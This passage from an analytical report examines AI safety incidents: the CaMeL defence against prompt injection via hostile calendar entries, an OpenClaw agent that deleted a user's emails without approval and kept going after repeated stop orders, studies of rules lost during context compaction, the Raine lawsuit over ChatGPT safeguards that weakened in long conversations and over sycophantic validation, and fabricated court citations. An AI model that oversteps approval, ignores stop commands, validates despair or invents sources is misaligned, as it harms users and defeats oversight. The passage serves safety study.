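3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may receive it, and the labels carry over to anything computed from that value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

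Suppose the user asks Claude to find the time of Friday's meeting and email it to Maria. The privileged model writes a program that reads the calendar, extracts a time and sends it to Maria's address. A hostile calendar entry might corrupt the time, but it can't add a step that runs a command, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the entry. If the user instead asked Claude to send something to an address found in the entry, the label would mark the address as coming from an outsider, and the policy could require confirmation.

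On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. The guarantee covers actions and data flows but not the truth of what the model writes, so the invoice fraud could still succeed.

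Somebody also has to write the policies. A developer can write general ones, but only an accountant's employer knows whether she may send a particular spreadsheet to an outside auditor. Policies that are too loose let attacks through, but tightening them too far produces a stream of confirmation requests, which brings back the problem of user fatigue.

A request like the one LayerX typed is especially hard for this design to handle. A user who types "Take care of it" expects the assistant to work out what to do by reading the calendar, which CaMeL's planning model isn't allowed to do. The system could ask the user to be more specific, or offer a fixed set of actions such as accepting, declining and moving meetings. Either would stop the attack but give the user less than the open-ended help they wanted.

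## An email agent that lost the instruction to wait for approval

An assistant with access to a mailbox can do damage even without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an AI agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent started deleting emails without approval and continued while she typed orders to stop. Alignment is the part of ML safety that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, so Yue knew the subject far better than most users.

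### Yue's inbox

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's accounts and can run around the clock. Yue ran it on a Mac mini. She had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. According to Tom's Hardware, it was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts when she asked it to look at her personal inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

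Willison (2026), who reproduced Yue's post on his weblog, describes the accompanying screenshot. The agent was running commands to trash everything in the mailbox older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. One command was labelled "Nuclear option". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, and she rushed to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

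Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both give the figure as "hundreds". Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford repeating this on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. Yue's post gives no number. Mail services usually let people recover trashed messages for a while, so the lasting harm may have been small.

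Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible, but her post does not include the summary the agent was working from, which would settle the matter. Another user suggested that standing instructions to "be proactive" might have been to blame. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find before the incident, but might have missed something.

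The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue questioned the agent afterwards, it answered that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This answer is weak evidence either way about Yue's explanation, even though it appears to contradict it. Her question could have supplied the missing rule, and language models readily agree with accusations.

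### How a summary loses a rule

Compaction is a routine operation. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) and OpenClaw's documentation describe much the same procedure:

1. When the history of messages, replies and tool results approaches the context window's limit, the software asks a model to summarise the older part. OpenClaw uses the agent's own model unless the user chooses another.
2. The summary replaces the older part. OpenClaw leaves recent messages as they were.
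3. The agent continues from the summary. The full conversation stays on disk, but whatever the summary omitted no longer reaches the model.

Yue's instruction was a sentence of perhaps 25 tokens, which is 0.025% of a 100,000-token history made up mostly of email. The agent could also continue without it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, whereas a constraint is needed only to do the task correctly. An agent that has lost track of the emails can read them again, but it has nowhere to look up a rule that the user typed once into a chat.

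The prompt used to request a summary can add to the problem. *对话历史越来越长,OpenClaw 是怎么「压缩」掉的?*, a Chinese-language reading of OpenClaw's source code, quotes the prompt for merging several partial summaries. That prompt includes an instruction to preserve constraints, at the end of a line about to-do items and open questions. It also covers the user's last request and the progress of any batch operation. Its final instruction is to prioritise recent context over older history, which makes a rule from the start of a long session more likely to be lost. Yue's agent also had permission to archive mail in other accounts, and a summary that described the whole session as "cleaning up inboxes" would have extended that permission to an inbox where she had withheld it.

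Repetition makes a small risk large. If each compaction keeps the rule with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody restates it, then

P(rule survives n compactions) = pⁿ

If the rule has a p = 0.95 chance of surviving each compaction, it survives ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and after fourteen it has more likely been lost than kept. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, made a similar point that an agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time.

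### Experiments on lost instructions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's accident in an experiment, reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it to suggest deletions but wait for approval before acting. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

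The "continue" message came only after compaction, so it may account for part of that difference. Comparing the 100 compacted sessions with one another avoids this problem. The summary lost the rule in 75 of them, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted mail in 2 (8%). Losing the rule therefore made deletion much more likely, but keeping it did not always prevent deletion. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 sessions. In one session the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, and a reminder may not undo such a change.

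In a broader test of chat, tool use and web research, the summaries kept only 17% of users' rules on average. A good commercial agent would probably keep more. Most of the models writing the summaries were open-weight, and some were small. The researchers also built many of the long sessions by joining separate conversations, so a rule from the first might reasonably look out of date by the last.

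Salle and colleagues tested stronger models. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent has to recreate a piece of software, and the opening prompt sets three rules against cheating. On average, 0.51 rules were missing from Claude Opus 4.6's summaries, 1.76 from GPT-5.4's and 2.73 from GPT-5.3-Codex's. Across models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth.

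These figures don't fit a constant p. An average loss of 0.92 rules out of three means that about 69% survive the first compaction. At that rate only 2% would survive ten, but about 36% did. This is probably because the average combines models that lose nearly all the rules immediately with models that keep most of them for a long time. For a particular agent, the choice of model may matter more than the number of compactions.

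The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary preserved 81% of them, far more than in the artificial sessions. But summaries dropped 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, the kind Yue gave, compared with 6% of the descriptions of what to build. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well on the benchmarks however often the software compacted their histories, so a developer who looked only at scores would have missed these losses. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so they didn't show that lost rules led to it.

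In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how compaction affects behaviour. Chen gave seven models rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later gave them a request that would break the rule. No model complied while the rule was still in its context. After one compaction, they complied in 30% of 189 trials, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never seen the rule complied in 47%, so compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. These rates are higher than a system that allowed longer summaries would produce, because Chen set a tight word limit. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the violation rate fell from 28% to 7%.

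The quality of the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message (the developer's standing instructions), which the software left intact. When the same rules were in a user's message, violations rose by 50 percentage points after compaction. Compaction weakened company rules much more than general prohibitions that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, although trained safeguards can weaken in long conversations for other reasons.

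Chen cites Gamage (2026), which found that models broke prohibitions more often as a conversation grew longer, even without compaction. To rule out length as the cause, Chen tested a history of only 5,900 tokens, which is short for an agent. Yue's session was much longer, so both compaction and length could have contributed.

### Three failures in three fields

A lost instruction could explain why the agent began to delete, but not why it was able to delete or why Yue couldn't stop it. Any one of three safeguards, each from a different discipline, would have prevented the accident or cut it short.

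Keeping the instruction is a problem for ML safety, where researchers have proposed simple remedies. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rules into a separate list, which the software attached to every new summary. The list captured more than 90% of the rules. On two-option questions about what to do next, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Chen exempted the rules from compaction, which added about 47 tokens each time. Violations fell to zero, and agents still carried out 99% of permitted actions. Both remedies change the software around the model and require no retraining. But the model still receives the rule as text and may disregard it, as it did in two of the 25 inbox sessions where the rule survived.

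The stop control is a human factors problem. Someone who sees her mail disappearing will type whatever comes to mind, and Yue had no other working control from her phone. OpenClaw already recognised certain stop phrases, but the changes its maintainers made afterwards suggest that hers were not among them. The software would then have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as one more message for the model to interpret. An emergency stop on an industrial machine is a large button that works regardless of what the controller is doing, and the equivalent here would be a button in the chat that ends the running process. The trial should include pressing this button during a harmless task, so that the user knows whether it works.

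A security specialist would have looked first at the agent's permission to delete. Yue had asked for suggestions, which require only read access, and a restriction enforced outside the model can't be lost from a summary. But she also wanted the same agent to archive mail in other accounts, so she would have needed separate permissions for each account and an extra step to grant the power to delete once she had approved the list. Many people would find that tedious and grant everything at the start.

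There is little sign that specialists in these fields passed the problem to one another. The AI Incident Database lists Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, among the developers and Yue among the deployers. Yue was also the user and the person harmed. Governance usually works through an employer, a contract or a regulator, but none of these appears in accounts of the incident. OpenClaw's open-source licence provides no warranty. So Yue alone had to choose the permissions, test the agent and supervise it, while using a new tool on her own mail. Engineers who analyse the whole system, for instance with STPA, would examine these three safeguards together.

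### Why the test inbox misled her

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. Her confidence was reasonable for small inboxes. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n, so 60 clean trials would suggest a rate below 5%. But the limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, as her account implies, even a thousand clean trials would not have shown how the agent would behave after compaction.

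This is an unusual distribution shift because the real emails may not have differed in kind from the test emails. There were more of them, and at a certain volume the software started a process that had never run before. Wang and colleagues found that length can matter a lot. In their tool-use sessions, some summaries kept about 90% of the rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer when it was 100,000.

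Anyone who knew about the mechanism could easily have run a better test. OpenClaw has a command, /compact, that forces a compaction at any time. Yue could have given her instruction in the test inbox, typed /compact, told the agent to continue and checked whether it still waited for approval. She would have needed to repeat the test several times, because in the laboratory version the agent stayed within its instructions in 70 of 100 sessions.

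### What the maintainers changed

The quickest response was a change to the stop control. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and similar phrases in several languages, with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The Openclaw Newsletter covered the release in the same issue as the news about Yue's inbox. Two of her three orders would now work. The third, "Stop don't do anything", probably wouldn't, because the phrase has to stand alone in the message and the release notes don't list that wording. Strict matching keeps the agent from halting whenever someone mentions the word "stop", but a frightened user still has to come up with a recognised phrase.

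The maintainers also changed compaction that week, to solve a different problem. A 27 February change to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction* (2026) records that summaries would now preserve "opaque identifiers", strings such as reference codes that are useless if the model copies them inexactly. This helps an agent finish its task but doesn't preserve rules about how the agent should do it.

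Earlier versions of the page had publicly described compaction since January. According to one copy of OpenClaw's documentation, the software prompts the agent to save important notes to memory files before compacting, which "prevents context loss." That claim is too strong, because the model still has to identify a passing instruction as important enough to save.

Most of the advice that followed was for users. VelvetShark, who wrote a guide to OpenClaw's memory, points out that Yue gave her rule in chat and never saved it to a file. Solomon Neas' *Compaction & Context Tuning* explains a setting that reinserts chosen sections of an instruction file after every compaction, and recommends always including the safety rules. This is close to Chen's remedy and ought to work for permanent rules, but the user has to know that the setting exists, write the rule into the right file and select the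 right section. Few people would do this for a request about one inbox on one afternoon, and Yue, who works on alignment, had not. The maintainers could spare users this work by copying such rules automatically, as Wang and colleagues did, or could show the user after each compaction which instructions the agent still has.

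## Safeguards that weakened over long conversations: Raine v. OpenAI

Yue typed her rule into a chat, where a summary could drop it. Developers train their most important safeguards into the model, so no summary can remove them, but they can still weaken. On 26 August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. On the same day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian. He had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he took his own life on 11 April 2025.

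### The allegations and the August statement

The Raines give their account in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his anxiety and loneliness. The Raines allege that from January 2025 the chatbot, then running on GPT-4o, gave him information about methods of suicide, and that it discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. They say his daily use rose from under an hour in December to nearly four hours by March.

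The Raine family alleges that OpenAI had plenty of warning. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the original complaint alleges that the company's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam. The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation and scored a photograph he uploaded on his last night at 0% for self-harm risk. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

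OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that the company's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers, separate programs that check for harmful content, had sometimes underestimated how severe that content was. The post refers to recent cases of people in crisis, but it doesn't name Adam or say that these weaknesses affected his conversations.

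The Raines' lawyers use this admission against OpenAI, but they call the long-conversation explanation "a distraction" and blame changes to the company's rules for the model. Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with instructions to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, says this evidence changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The lawyers also say ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange, which conversation length couldn't explain.

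The quoted rules show that OpenAI changed its policy, but not why. The complaint interprets the 2022 rule too broadly, as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a user who says he feels suicidal isn't necessarily asking for any of that. OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to such users with empathy and steer them towards help. The two explanations are compatible. A chatbot that stays in the conversation may comfort someone whom a refusal would have left alone, but every later answer then has to be safe. If safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, instructing the chatbot never to quit prolongs the conversations in which they are least reliable.

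### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's central claim that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Insurance Journal (2025) adds that it referred him to crisis resources and trusted people. Adam had also told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

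*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI's filing attributes the harm partly to the teenager's "failure to heed warnings" and to other people's failure to respond to his obvious distress. The filing also argues that he tried to get round the safeguards. Lawler, in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*, reports that OpenAI also cites its terms of use, which required parental consent for teenagers and prohibited both bypassing safeguards and using ChatGPT for self-harm. The company also invokes Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

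This defence is serious, because more than 100 referrals are hard to reconcile with OpenAI having simply abandoned users in crisis, and the clinicians cited in the complaint recommended much the same response. Causation is also hard to prove when suicidal thoughts began years earlier, and the complaint itself quotes Adam saying that his began at about age 11.

The number of referrals doesn't show whether the safeguard weakened. Suppose a user sends 600 messages that call for a referral and gets 100 referrals. These could be spread evenly or all come in the first 200 messages, and only the second pattern fits OpenAI's August description. Telling these patterns apart would require the dates of the referrals and the unsafe answers, which the transcripts should contain.

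The terms-of-use defence may succeed in court, but the terms do little to protect a teenager in crisis, who is unlikely to be thinking about them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told PC Gamer and other outlets that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

### Why a trained safeguard might weaken

OpenAI's statement doesn't explain the cause. Models learn safe behaviour from examples, and if most examples consist of one request and one good answer, the two-hundredth message of an intimate conversation is unlike what the model was trained on (a distribution shift). OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-4o's training to show whether most of its examples were like this, but more is known about its testing.

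OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an older set of test requests, on which recent models scored almost perfectly, and a newer set, Production Benchmarks, with many rounds of conversation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a safe answer to every self-harm request in the older set, but in the newer set scored 84.9% for conversations about self-harm intent and 73.5% for those seeking instructions.

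The Raines cite the 73.5% as evidence that single-question tests had concealed the danger. The comparison supports them only in part, because OpenAI had also made the new conversations deliberately harder. The scores may come from a later version of GPT-4o than the one Adam used, too. A cleaner experiment would put the same final request at different points in otherwise similar conversations and measure

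loss of safety at length n = P(safe answer after 1 message) − P(safe answer after n messages)

The published GPT-4o scores don't isolate this quantity, but they show that the older test had become too easy to reveal failures that a harder test could find.

Outside researchers relied on set questions too. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which Ryan McBain and his co-authors sorted 30 questions about suicide by risk, with advice from psychiatrists and clinical psychologists. Three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions, but varied in how they responded to high-risk questions that were slightly more indirect. Such a test can't detect a failure that appears only after weeks of conversation.

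Accumulated context is another possible cause. The model's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so after hundreds of warm and accepting messages it is likely to produce another, even when it should firmly refuse. This would fit Gamage's finding that models break prohibitions more often as conversations grow longer.

A model can also make too little use of its context. A question that looks innocent alone may mean something else after a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, and a classifier that scores each message separately will miss the connection. If the user opens a new chat, the earlier disclosure may not be in the model's context. The alleged 0% score could be an error of this kind. Safeguards that ignore earlier messages need a different remedy from safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows, because they have to take more account of the conversation's history.

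Agreement with the user, which ML researchers call sycophancy, could make either problem worse. A model that tends to validate whatever a person says will also validate despair, and its reply then becomes part of the context for its next reply. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, though that version may have been released too late to have affected Adam. On a later test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052.

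The Raines also allege that GPT-4o's memory, human-like manner and constant availability made Adam emotionally dependent on it. This is a different problem from over-reliance on the system's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) treats emotional reliance as a concern when someone becomes exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show signs of heightened attachment, but warns that such rare events are hard to measure.

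### Testing whole conversations

OpenAI has since changed its tests in two steps, each bringing them closer to how people use ChatGPT. The Production Benchmarks gave the model a prepared conversation and graded its final answer. This shows how a model responds once a conversation has become difficult, but not whether its own replies would have led the conversation there. Early in 2026 OpenAI added simulated users that react to what the model writes and try to draw out a bad answer. Graders then check every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says this can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges.

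| Test | What it grades | Share of safe self-harm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Older set | Answers to short requests | GPT-4o: 100% |
| Production Benchmarks, requests for instructions | Last answer in a prepared conversation | GPT-4o: 73.5%; GPT-5, August 2025: 80.5%; GPT-5, October 2025: 89.0% |
| Simulated users | Every answer in an evolving conversation | GPT-5.1 Instant: 84.2%; GPT-5.2: 97.6%; GPT-5.3: 92.4%; GPT-5.5: 91.3% |

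Scores can't be compared across rows because the conversations and grading differ. Within the last row, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.2 did better than both of its successors, so users can't assume that each release is safer than the last. OpenAI calls the two most recent models largely comparable.

A score of 91.3% also means something different over a whole conversation. If each reply failed independently, the chance of ten safe replies in a row would be

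0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more than 40% of ten-reply conversations would have none. Real conversations should also have fewer failures, because the simulated users were adversarial and OpenAI tested the model without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards. But the system card doesn't give the share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer, which would matter more to a parent.

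In October 2025 OpenAI tested the effect of length more directly, using long conversations based on real situations and selected because they were likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them, and reported that the October version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor and that its safety held up better as conversations grew. This is the most relevant evidence that the weakness can be reduced, but OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of conversations in the set. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader rated 91% of the October version's responses as compliant, up from 77% for the August version.

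Mental health experts also judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. But the clinicians who scored such responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so they would still disagree about some answers even if the model did exactly as its developers intended.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a remedy for warning signs that are scattered across separate chats. When a conversation contains information relevant to a serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note, which ChatGPT can consult in a later chat to respond more cautiously. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns. Unlike the summary that probably lost a safeguard in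 Yue's case, these notes are meant to preserve one.

The same update trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a single conversation. In tests that used one long conversation, OpenAI reports a 50% improvement in safe responses where the risk was suicide or self-harm, and a 16% improvement where it was harm to others. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements across several conversations were 39% for suicide or self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

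OpenAI didn't publish the rates from which these gains started, but the percentages put a ceiling on them. If b is the earlier share of safe responses and the 50% is a relative increase, then

1.5 × b ≤ 1, so b ≤ 0.67

Before the update, the model would have given the intended safe response in at most two-thirds of the long self-harm tests. OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability on its October set, so that set must have been easier, or at least different. Since OpenAI designed the May cases to be challenging, neither figure gives the failure rate in ordinary use.

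OpenAI also evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries therefore contained errors, and an inaccurate one could cause ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as suspicious. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries, so the safeguard appears to have little downside for most people.

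### Where OpenAI sent the remedy

OpenAI's terms made users responsible for obtaining consent and avoiding prohibited conversations. ChatGPT referred people in danger to crisis services, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the UK. These services have trained staff, which a chatbot lacks, but they can help only if the person contacts them. If the person ignores the referral, OpenAI may be the only organisation that knows about the danger.

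In August 2025 OpenAI was already sending conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could contact the police about an imminent threat. It didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. There is also a good statistical argument for caution about police referrals. OpenAI estimated in October that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it would correctly flag 135,000 and wrongly flag about 998,500, so only 12% of its alerts would be right. Calling the police on all of them would be intrusive and sometimes dangerous. False alarms do less harm when the response is gentler, such as a more cautious model or review by trained staff.

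OpenAI then announced parental controls and considered letting users nominate a trusted contact for ChatGPT to alert in severe cases. The Raines object that the controls are optional and that parents have to find, understand and activate them. A parent who does so may well notice a problem sooner, but the controls don't help children whose parents are less attentive. A trusted contact would better suit people who would accept help from a friend but not call a stranger, though they would have to choose the contact before a crisis.

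OpenAI has also done much of the safety work itself, with help from clinicians. By October 2025, more than 170 clinicians had written ideal answers, rated responses or given other advice. OpenAI began redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. These measures don't depend on a distressed user making a good decision, which is their main advantage over the terms of use.

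### The courts and the states

The families want the courts to decide whether all this was enough. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), signed on 3 February, coordinated *Raine* with related cases from several California counties. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge paused the 12 suits until a trial judge was assigned. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says the shared issue is whether GPT-4o was a defective product.

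Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Florida had sued in June, also naming the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Because the main accusation concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

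Four more private suits reached the San Francisco court on the same day as the states' suits. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which expects all four to join the coordinated proceeding. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to end a separate suit over a murder-suicide. A ruling that a case may continue doesn't establish that its allegations are true.

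On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. According to TIME, the Raines' lawyers will have to prove that the company knew of the risks and disregarded them, so when it learned of them matters a great deal.

### Whether OpenAI could have acted earlier

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" about the weakness, but didn't say when. The Raines infer that it learned of it either through testing before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 or in the months that followed. That is plausible, but OpenAI published the statement four months after Adam's death, so it can't show what the company knew while he was alive.

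It is easier to show that OpenAI had the means to look for the problem. ChatGPT had been public since 2022, so the company could have built longer tests from real conversations. It also had some expert advice, since its May 2026 post mentions more than two years of collaboration with mental health and safety experts. GPT-4o's memory feature already carried personal details from one chat to another, and the Raines say it was on by default. Storing information between chats was therefore not what stood in the way of something like a safety summary. Deciding which information signals danger, and how long to keep it, is harder and requires clinical judgement.

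OpenAI's models improved quickly once the company measured the problem. According to OpenAI's published figures, unsafe answers to requests for self-harm instructions fell from 19.5% to 11.0% on the Production Benchmarks between the versions of GPT-5 dated 15 August and 3 October 2025. On a new test of emotional reliance, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Some of that gain may reflect training aimed at the behaviour the test was built to measure, and GPT-5 was a newer model than the one Adam used. Even so, these changes took only seven weeks, so OpenAI could probably have reduced the hazard earlier if it had measured it earlier, though nobody can tell from these scores whether that would have saved Adam.

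OpenAI's choice of what to measure before a release seems to have mattered more than what its specialists knew. According to its August 2025 system card, the company was still asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers, whose work overlaps with human factors, how to define and evaluate emotional dependency. It did not announce until October that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Dedicated tests for users under 18 first appeared in August 2026 (OpenAI), 16 months after Adam died.

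This case is better evidence of a gap between disciplines than the earlier ones, because one company was responsible for both the model and the product. But rushed testing is another possible explanation. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event. If so, specialists who understood long conversations might still have had no time to test them.

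## Invented citations in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court cases. This is a form of hallucination, in which a model writes a false statement as if it were fact. Courts expect lawyers to notice when a case in their brief doesn't exist, and the rules requiring this are older than language models. Lawyers have still filed invented cases in every year since 2023.

### From one New York brief to 2,334 decisions

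The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for his research, and the brief cited seven cases that did not exist. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts that for one of these cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the brief listed a real judge from her own court on the panel. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT answered that the case was real.

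In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty over a filing that cited invented opinions. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, he found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court. He wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" a line that appeals courts have begun to quote back to lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled suspecting at the time that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake.

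In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It contained 116 cases that May and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, the date of Robert's (2026) interview, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. Charlotin generally includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions for unconfirmed allegations, and he doesn't try to count false citations that no court discussed.

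The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The fall may be real, but it is probably smaller than the latest figures show, because he keeps finding older decisions. Vaquill recorded a total of 2,184 on 12 October, so about 150 cases joined the database over the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 or so of the additions came from earlier quarters. Courts can also take months to rule on a filing, so a fall in decisions reflects filings made some time earlier.

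Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in the database for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. Even if the quarterly totals have peaked, American judges dealt with many more such cases in 2026 than in any earlier year.

It is debatable whether 2,334 is a large number. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", and he has no commercial reason to play the problem down, since he offers a citation checker with paid plans, as *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) points out. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. But nobody knows how many of those lawsuits involved AI-assisted filings, so the ratio isn't an error rate for lawyers who use AI. It also leaves out invented citations that nobody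 caught.

### The duty to check

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A man had sued his local council for temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates.

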